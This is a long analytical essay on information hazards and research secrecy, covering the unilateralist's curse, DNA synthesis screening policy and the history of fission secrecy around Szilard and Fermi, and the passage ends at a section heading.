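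Drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous even if the idea is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva agreements, Japan concluded that such weapons must be useful and developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological programme. Clumsy censorship can also draw attention to an idea. *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

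Information that helps attackers cause harm may also help people prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which effect is stronger. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could use it. They ask the same two questions about defenders, and also how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to put in place.

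How much open publication adds to the danger varies greatly between fields. If someone finds a flaw in a program, the developer can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, since software flaws are much easier to find than new scientific results. Publishing the flaw therefore often helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the developer has had time to prepare the fix.

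By contrast, a security flaw published in 2003 was hard to fix. Many large buildings have a master key that opens every door, and a researcher showed how to work out its shape from an ordinary key to one of the doors. He said the only completely effective remedy was to replace the whole system. That can't be done over the internet, so most buildings would have stayed vulnerable long after the method became public.

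Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge would help countries build nuclear weapons but not defend against them. If two hostile countries both received the design, each would gain far more ability to destroy the other's cities than to protect its own. The effect of publishing research on pathogens is less one-sided, because people can develop vaccines against some viruses, though they still have none against HIV.

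Shevlane and Dafoe developed these comparisons to advise AI researchers, many of whom had borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They do not weigh this against the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and faster discovery.

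Withholding information can also harm defenders when the danger turns out to be smaller than it looked. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. The journal agreed to let them withhold the genetic sequence because nobody had an antitoxin, but this severely limited the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than it had seemed and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

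Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure might have been better in this case, since even the worst outcome looked more like a new weapon of terror than a global catastrophe. They would demand a stronger reason for publishing anything that could help someone create vaccine-resistant smallpox. A mistake there could threaten civilisation, so they treat uncertainty about the size of a hazard as a reason for caution.

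### What a paper leaves out

Publishing a discovery adds nothing to the abilities of people who would have made it themselves or who cannot use it. It makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its size depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight might help an expert team that had narrowly missed it, while finished code might help people who could never have written it.

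Suppose making a dangerous pathogen requires a design, a difficult laboratory technique and special equipment. Among a million trained biologists, one in 100 could work out the design, one in ten has mastered the technique, and one in ten has the equipment. If these three things are unrelated, 100 biologists could make the pathogen. Once someone publishes the design, anyone with the technique and equipment can make it, so the number rises to 10,000.

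In reality, biologists with one of these abilities are probably more likely to have the others. Suppose the same 100,000 biologists have both the technique and the equipment, and they include all 10,000 who could work out the design. Publication would then raise the number of capable biologists from 10,000 to 100,000. This is a tenfold increase instead of a hundredfold one, but it adds more people.

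Lewis and colleagues compare such projects to puzzles. Revealing one piece is less hazardous if many others are still missing, and the most hazardous piece to reveal is the hardest one to find. That piece may be a practical skill, which biologists rarely write down in full and often have to learn at the bench. Lewis and colleagues think the need for such skills may be an important barrier to misuse, but warn that it could weaken as science becomes more accessible. A paper may therefore become more dangerous long after it appears. If every biologist in the example learned the technique, the published design, which nobody could withdraw, would enable 100,000 people to make the pathogen instead of 10,000.

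A publication can be almost harmless if its readers lack the materials to use it. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts an actor towards $E$ only if it can make a civilisation-ending weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, but he still puts $E$ for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. A pathogen, by contrast, reproduces, so an attacker would need much less material and the victims would help spread it.

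Readers who don't want to hurt anyone also add to the danger, because $P$, the yearly chance that one capable actor triggers the disaster, includes accidents. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* reports that in 2003 and 2004, incidents at three laboratories working with the SARS virus infected six people. In 2015 the United States discovered that it had sent out live anthrax, instead of the inactivated form, in 575 shipments to eight countries over a decade. If publication leads a hundred more laboratories to repeat a dangerous experiment, each can have such an accident. But secrecy can also cause accidents, because a team that has never heard of a danger may create it while trying to do something harmless.

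The effect of rediscovery depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are a few sophisticated groups, they probably already know anything easy to discover, so Lewis and colleagues think defenders might as well know it too. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them might never have made it on their own.

Scientists sometimes argue that if they don't publish a result, someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to set this aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Ten teams with the same result might all publish because each expects the others to, even if every team would have preferred that nobody did. Bostrom adds that a scientist almost always has some effect on when a discovery arrives. If a project made no difference to that date, it would waste time and money, and the scientist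 should stop for that reason.

### When secrecy is safer

To compare the risks of secrecy and publication, suppose that $P$ is $10^{-7}$, the value Sotos says Cooper used in his simulation. This value is a guess. Suppose also that one use of the technology ends civilisation, and that a successful defence removes the danger completely. When the total risk is small, the survival formula gives a risk of approximately $E$ times $P$ times the number of years before the defence arrives.

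If the discovery stays secret, 100 actors can use it and the defence takes ten years to develop. The risk is $100 \times 10^{-7} \times 10$, or 0.0001. If its discoverers publish it, 10,000 actors can use it, but more people work on the defence, which arrives in five years. The risk is then 0.005, fifty times as high, because publication multiplies the number of capable actors by 100 but only halves the time in danger.

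This assumes that the secret holds. Suppose instead that others rediscover it after two years and spread it to 10,000 actors, while the defence still takes ten years. The first two years add only 0.00002 to the risk, but the remaining eight add 0.008, so publishing at the start would have been safer.

| What happens | Years with 100 actors | Years with 10,000 actors | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
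| The secret holds until the defence arrives in year 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| The discoverers publish at once, and the defence arrives in year 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.005 |
| The secret spreads in year 2, and the defence arrives in year 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.008 |
| The secret spreads in year 2, and the defence arrives in year 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.005 |
| The secret spreads in year 2, and the defence arrives in year 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.003 |

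In the fourth row, the defence arrives five years after rediscovery, just as it would have arrived five years after publication. Secrecy delays the dangerous period by two years but does not shorten it, so the total risk is almost exactly the same. In the last row, defenders make as much progress during the two years of secrecy as they would have made in the open, and the risk falls by about two-fifths.

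In all these cases, secrecy is safer if it lasts longer than the delay it causes in the defence. In the third row, secrecy delays the defence by five years, so the secret would have had to last slightly more than five years to be worth keeping. A short delay helps only if defenders use it well.

Secrecy does badly in the third row because potential attackers learn the secret but defenders don't. That could happen if criminals or hostile governments made the discovery and shared it quietly. If an open journal published it, defenders would learn of it at the same time, and the fourth row would be more realistic. Someone who withholds a result therefore needs a way to find out whether others have it.

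The same calculation can include leaks, and even a small difference in how trustworthy people are can change whether publication or secrecy is safer. Suppose that each of the 100 insiders has a one in a thousand chance per year of leaking the secret, that a leak spreads it to 10,000 actors, and that the defence takes ten years regardless. The average risk is then about 0.0037, which is lower than the risk from publication. If each insider's chance is two in a thousand, the risk rises to about 0.0057 and publication is safer.

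As long as $P$ is the same for everyone, its value does not affect which option is safer, only by how much. If $P$ were $10^{-3}$, disaster would be practically certain within five years of publication, but there would be a 63% chance of disaster during ten years of perfect secrecy. Bostrom similarly argues that halving the number of people who would want to cause a catastrophe might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know to within several powers of ten how many such people it would take, and half the current number might still be more than enough.

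The answer can change if the insiders are more dangerous than everyone else. If the 100 insiders were weapons programmes with a $P$ of $10^{-5}$, each would be a hundred times as likely as an ordinary reader to cause a disaster. The risk would then be about 0.01 whether the discovery was secret or public, because secrecy would double the time without a defence against the most dangerous actors.

The risk also depends on how many people could use a published method. Sotos found about 180,000 names that each appeared on five or more scientific publications about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If publication enabled that many people to end civilisation, and the defence still took five years, the risk would be about 9%. If Hanson is right that small groups are not becoming more destructive, publication might enable hardly anyone to do so. Publishing would then be the safer choice if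 it led to an earlier defence.

Some technologies may have no defence. Sotos accepts as a truism that defensive technology generally lags behind offensive technology, and Bostrom thinks there may never be adequate protection against nuclear weapons. If the technology in the example had no defence, the yearly risk would be one in 100,000 while it stayed secret and one in a thousand forever afterwards. Each year of secrecy would still be worth having, but it would only postpone the higher risk. This is why Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure".

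A stopgap can still be valuable if a defence is coming. With 10,000 capable actors, each month carries a risk of about one in 12,000. If the date of the defence is already fixed, publishing a month later avoids that risk. For a technology that would kill eight billion people, that saves about 670,000 lives on average.

The discoverers could also share the result only with defenders. Suppose they tell another 100 trusted people, and the defence then takes five years to produce. If the secret holds, the risk is $200 \times 10^{-7} \times 5$, or 0.0001, the same as for ten years of secrecy among the original 100. If each insider has a one in a thousand chance per year of leaking, the risk is about 0.0019, roughly half the risk if they had told nobody else. Twice as many people could leak the secret, but they would have to keep it for only half as long, and a leak would leave fewer years before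 the defence arrived.

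## Choosing who decides and how access is limited

Several groups may hold the same dangerous result, and any of them can publish it against the wishes of the rest. The comparison of secrecy with publication left out this problem because it treated the discoverers as a single group with a single policy. Well-meaning actors take a risky step too often when any one of them can take it alone, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

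In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, or it might help someone make a devastating weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become common knowledge.

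### Why the most optimistic group decides

Suppose that $n$ groups hold a dangerous result, and each has a probability $p$ of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them get it right is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 10%, this comes to 41% for five groups and 88% for 20.

Nobody in this calculation is selfish or unusually careless, but the group with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

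The curse is worst for results whose harm is hard to judge. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if publication would do harm of size 1 and estimates of its value typically miss by about 1, four groups are enough for a roughly 50% chance that at least one will publish. If the harm is three times as large and the errors are no bigger, the chance is below 3% even with 20 groups.

The formula overstates the danger if the groups make the same mistakes. If all 20 relied on one faulty safety study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would stay at 10%. Real groups probably share some of their mistakes, because they read much of the same literature.

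### Deliberating, adjusting and deferring

The groups could try to resolve this by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which may show the optimist what the others have noticed. But they may not know who else has the result, and telling people about it may be the step they disagree over. People also often still disagree after hearing the same evidence.

A group can allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Its decision to publish makes a difference only if every other group has decided against publishing, so it should ask how likely the result is to be safe in that case. Suppose that safe and dangerous results are equally common, and that each of five groups judges correctly nine times in ten. A group that thinks a result is safe would be 90% confident based on its own judgment alone. But if the other four have independently concluded that the result is dangerous, the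 odds are 729 to 1 that they are right.

If every group reasoned this way and stayed silent, nobody would publish safe results either. Bostrom and colleagues instead calculate how favourable an estimate should be before a group acts on it. In their example, where the true values vary about as much as the errors, each group should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 when there are two groups, or at least 1 when there are four, rather than on any estimate above zero. They doubt that people could often make this calculation in practice, because a discovery's benefits and harms rarely reduce to a single number.

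The remaining remedy is to let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Each group keeps its own opinion but follows a common rule. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person able to publish decide, stops the chance of a mistake from growing with the number of people. The groups could also follow an existing law or custom, or take a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can estimate how a vote would go. American microbiologists followed a common rule in 1974, when they agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had settled the safety questions together.

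It is hard to decide who should vote on a technology. A vote limited to people able to use it leaves out those who thought it too dangerous to develop. Including everyone it might harm means telling millions of people about it, which can't be done safely when the knowledge itself is dangerous.

### When anyone can veto

The curse also applies when any one of several bodies can block a project. The most pessimistic body then decides, and it stops useful work too often. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

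The table compares four rules for five groups. Each group has a 10% chance of judging a dangerous result safe and a 10% chance of judging a safe result dangerous.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a dangerous result | Chance of withholding a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any group can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen group decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any group can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

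A majority vote does well on both counts, but someone who fears the end of civilisation might still prefer the veto. The veto's drawback is easy to overlook because projects tend to face more than one. If a vaccine project needed approval from a university, a funder, a government and a journal, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the project would have a 34% chance of being wrongly blocked.

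All the rules that prevent hasty publication work only if everyone follows them. If a sixth group had the result and ignored the other five, the chance of publishing a dangerous result under majority voting would rise from 0.9% to about 11%. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem between countries, where scientists who defer to their national laws leave the decision to the most permissive nation.

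Deference also looks less attractive when applied to past cases. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. The officials who had access to them would probably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is not clear that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, emphasizes this admission.

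They answer that people may be more likely to remember the mavericks who succeeded than those who failed. Scholars of earlier centuries may also have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse would have helped correct this. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so they may no longer need that correction. None of the mavericks in the historical record could have ended civilisation, so even if most of them did good, we would learn little from them about how to handle the rare discovery that could.

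### Seven ways to limit access

Whoever decides also has to choose what to restrict. The table compares seven options by how they affect the number of capable actors ($E$) and the people who would develop defences or check the results.

| Restriction | Capable actors ($E$) | Work on defences | Outside checking | How it leaks | What the decider can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not doing the research | No increase | Defenders learn nothing from it | There is nothing to check | Someone else does the research | The research can start later |
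| Delay | Increase comes later | Only insiders can start early | Has to wait | Gossip or rediscovery during the delay | The delay can be longer or shorter, until publication |
| Removing key details | Increase limited to readers who can fill the gap | Slower if defenders need the details | Outsiders cannot fully repeat the work | Readers reconstruct what is missing | The details can come out later |
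| Staged release | Increases in steps | More defenders join at each stage | Expands at each stage | Early recipients pass it on | Later stages can stop, but copies remain |
| Access for vetted users | Increases with the number of users | Approved defenders can work | Approved users only | Users pass it on, or vetting fails | New users can be refused, but old ones keep what they learned |
| A service instead of the tool | Increases only by those who can evade the controls | Most defenders can use the service | Users can test the output but not inspect the tool | Users disguise requests or copy the tool | The provider can cut off any user |
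| State classification | Limited mainly to cleared staff | Confined to secret programmes | Cleared reviewers only | Spies, leaks and outsiders who work it out | The state can declassify, but cannot recall what is public |

Decision-makers can relax any of these restrictions later, but they cannot make people forget information that has already become public. This is a reason to start with a strict restriction when the danger is uncertain, as long as defenders can still do their work.

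Abandoning research is easiest to justify when the work has little defensive or other value. Bostrom suggests discouraging work on laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium with less energy and a smaller plant. He thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for making bombs easier to build. Pathogen research is a harder case, because the same experiment may help both attackers and defenders. In *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026), infectious disease experts warn that a new American ban on some of this research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

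Withholding details fails if outsiders can work them out, even when governments classify them. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four chose to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa get the bomb, but believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by letting a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues use the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, though they think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

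Vetting lets some outsiders check a technology, but someone has to choose them. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that AI developers may entrench inequalities between institutions if they give only some researchers access to their systems. It recommends common rules for granting access. Such rules would also make it harder for a developer to pick only friendly critics. Vetting is most useful while a technology is still difficult to use. Bostrom suggests that if only specialists in a particular type of laboratory could use a new biological weapon, closer screening of applicants for jobs there might noticeably reduce the risk for the first few years.

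### Selling the product instead of the machine

A service lets people use a capability without owning the tool that provides it. Bostrom's example is DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to a chosen sequence. He proposes having a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) recommends the same approach for AI. A developer that runs a system on its own computers can limit what users do with it, but users who have a copy can remove the limits.

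Many DNA suppliers already screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This screening does little to slow legitimate researchers, including those who work on vaccines.

But the customer can choose the supplier, so the curse applies here too. If each of 20 suppliers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly filling a dangerous order, a customer who tried them all would have an 88% chance of success. If the first supplier to refuse also alerted the police, and they arrested the customer at once, the chance would fall to 10%. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as refusing them. Having fewer suppliers, as Bostrom proposes, would also help.

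Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030 that reflect this problem. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want the results kept secret enough that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers would let an order through and go straight to them.

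Attackers might also break up their orders. New American screening rules cover only sequences of at least 50 units. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the rules, 王 (2026) describes the biologist Kevin Esvelt's concern that someone could buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, adds that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the rules do not cover the many benchtop synthesis machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines, but does not require it.

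### Authors, funders and journals

Researchers are the first to know about their work and usually understand it best. But they also have the most to gain from publishing, and nobody else may notice a danger they fail to mention. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is meant to make them more accountable. Scientists who apply for federal life sciences funding have to state in writing whether their experiments might make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways. A review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such research can lose their eligibility for this funding for up to five years.

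A funder can intervene before there is anything to leak, but it has to predict what an experiment will produce. Its incentives probably favour caution, since people will blame it for a disaster caused by research it funded but will rarely hear of a discovery it prevented. Under the same American policy, agencies may not fund research that meets the government's definition of dangerous. Borderline proposals go to an independent body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days and has to report publicly each year. These reports give outsiders some way to judge the funder, though they leave out sensitive information. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that also receive federal money for life sciences have to report any such work they know of.

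Journal editors know what the experiment found. But by the time they see a paper, its authors and their colleagues know too, and sending it to reviewers tells more people. Editors also want important papers, and an author rejected by one journal can try another, so a single cautious journal achieves little. In 2003 a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped to lift the curse, although the agreement had no legal force. The 2026 American policy doesn't bind journals either, and only suggests that they consider special review procedures for this research.

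### Companies and governments

A company knows its product and its customers, and can quickly change who has access. But caution costs it money. Gammack, who works in the DNA synthesis industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. A competitor that skips it may win the business. Firms have screened voluntarily for years, and members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, follow a common procedure. But they answer mostly to one another, so Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory. The researchers, technologists and former officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) want the same.

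*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, should give users different levels of access to AI based on their purpose. A regulator would lose no sales by refusing access, but it would know less about the AI than the company that built it.

A state can compel unwilling companies to cooperate, and its intelligence agencies may know who is trying to build a weapon. Voters and courts can hold it to account, but they struggle to when the decision is secret. A state may also want the dangerous technology for itself, and might classify a discovery to keep a military advantage even when sharing it with foreign defenders would be safer for everyone.

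The United States tightened its rules on DNA synthesis on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. They must check their customers, screen every order of 50 units or more, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, except for limited offline use. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

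But private laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. A future administration could also revise the policy, and the agency that must set the standards and test the screening systems has no guaranteed funding for that work. NTI therefore wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier, whoever the buyer is.

### Decisions across borders

Even a perfect national law would not bind suppliers in other countries. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and customers could order from wherever the rules are weakest. An international body could in principle bring all suppliers under one rule, but it would depend for information on members whose interests would often conflict. Voters would also have less control over it than over a national government. If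 it required unanimous agreement, a single country could block a useful rule, and if it didn't, outvoted countries might ignore the rule.

ChinaTalk suggests starting with talks between the United States and China on DNA screening, because neither country has a strong reason to oppose it and compliance is relatively easy to verify. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes a route that depends less on diplomacy. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures, and she recommends that the United States align its requirements with international technical standards. If foreign suppliers had to screen their orders to sell to American customers, many might adopt screening for everyone. But this would put no pressure on suppliers without American customers.

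## What withholding achieved in physics and biology

Scientists have tried several times to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop news about nuclear chain reactions from reaching Germany. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two influenza laboratories to leave details out of their papers. In 2024 a group of biologists openly described a new danger and asked their colleagues not to create it.

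### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard feared from the start what his idea of a nuclear chain reaction might lead to. He patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists working in the dangerous area should share their results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists responded coolly, according to the historian Weart (1976) in *Scientists with a secret*. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected he wanted the patent for money, and they found scientific secrecy alien.

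In January 1939 news reached New York that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard discussed secrecy with Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University after fleeing Italy, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

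On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he believed was studying the same question. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission did release neutrons. Weart, who had access to Szilard's papers, describes a more tentative letter. Szilard wrote that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, that he and his colleagues had reached no definite conclusion, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. The French waited some weeks, received no cable, and published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

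The Columbia physicists had made the same discovery independently and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to hold the papers.

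They soon heard about the French publication. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that silence would put pressure on Joliot, because the Americans would know his results but he would not know theirs.

Szilard and his friends nearly got everyone to follow a common rule. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf sent their proposal to Paris. Under it, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along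 with the plan. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, and so did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

Joliot refused to withhold publication. He believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind it. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and then the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A press release that mistakenly credited the Washington group with the French discovery made them think the important facts were already coming out in America.

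They also thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Physicists imagined a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, and the French were right that this would not work. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating a large amount of the rare isotope uranium-235. Joliot wrote in his last cable, "my opinion is to publish now", and the Columbia group then released its own papers.

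On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

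This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one unwilling group was enough to defeat a plan that almost everyone else had accepted. But Szilard's side also handled the approach badly. The promised cable arrived eight weeks after the letter, and Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

### The secrecy that worked

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. A government committee was supposed to coordinate American uranium research, but it left secrecy to the physicists. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* not to print his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He later persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard knew that not publishing was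 harder on young scientists, who had yet to make their names, and he suggested giving them extra pay.

The physicist Gregory Breit finally set up a system that worked. In June 1940 he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send his committee any papers related to fission before publishing them. Committee members read the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what Americans published on fission, although it had no legal power and the government took no part.

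Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because the danger had become obvious. The German army was defeating France, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also had an official position at the National Research Council, and he needed only American editors to cooperate.

The table shows what became of four important results.

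| Result | What its discoverers did | What others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible | Columbia held its papers for a few weeks, but the French published in March and April 1939 | Everyone could read it |
| A reactor could work with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons | Szilard withheld his calculations from February 1940 | French, German and Soviet physicists worked it out themselves |
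| Carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it can be the moderator | Fermi and Anderson withheld their measurement in spring 1940 | German physicists measured it wrongly and gave up on carbon |
| A reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that would undergo fission | Louis Turner withheld his paper from May 1940 | Two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process in June |

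### How much Germany lost

The carbon measurement is the best evidence that secrecy made a difference. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding it, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. Later in 1940, German experiments wrongly indicated that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

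But the secret mattered only because the Germans made a mistake. If they had measured carbon correctly, hiding the American figure would have gained nothing, just as hiding Szilard's calculations did not stop others from working out that a reactor was possible. The Germans also kept their own measurement secret, so physicists elsewhere had no chance to correct it. Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have had to extract plutonium and build a bomb in the middle of a war. Secrecy probably delayed the German reactor, but nobody can show that it prevented a German bomb.

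The secrecy also misled America's future allies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were already committed to deuterium, and the British followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Szilard's original plan would have let both groups see the manuscript, but by 1940 American physicists were keeping results within their own country, so neither group had the measurement.

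### What the missing papers revealed

Soviet physicists had learned a lot while foreign journals were still open. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the government to begin military work on atomic energy. Maslov based his case on recent research papers, most of them from abroad.

By then new papers had nearly stopped appearing. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, was an army lieutenant. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build a bomb too.

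The Soviet government had evidence of the bomb effort from spies as well as from the secrecy around it. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported that Britain and the United States were making massive efforts to build a fission weapon. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, after pressure from his own scientists as well as intelligence reports. It stayed so small that Kurchatov, its scientific director, later complained to the head of the secret police that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory". Flerov's inference therefore probably added to evidence the government already had from spies.

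Flerov was still right. When a field that was recently full of new results goes completely silent, an expert can infer that someone considers it important. Breit's committee did release papers it considered harmless, but these were not enough to hide the change from Flerov.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States had used two. We can't tell how much sooner it would have succeeded if Americans had published everything, because its progress also depended on spies, capable physicists and building an enormous industry. After August 1945 everyone knew that a bomb was possible. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who tried to work out its technical details that autumn. They had never worked on the bomb project, so they had no legal duty to keep its secrets. They sympathised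 with colleagues who argued that restrictions on nuclear science might gain time but would sharply reduce American scientific productivity.

Fission was unusually well suited to secrecy. Only a few laboratories could do the crucial experiments, a handful of editors could stop the papers, and a bomb needed materials that only a state could produce. Most leaks would have helped only governments that already had nuclear physicists. If Szilard had instead discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons, a single leak could have been disastrous.

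### The bird flu papers

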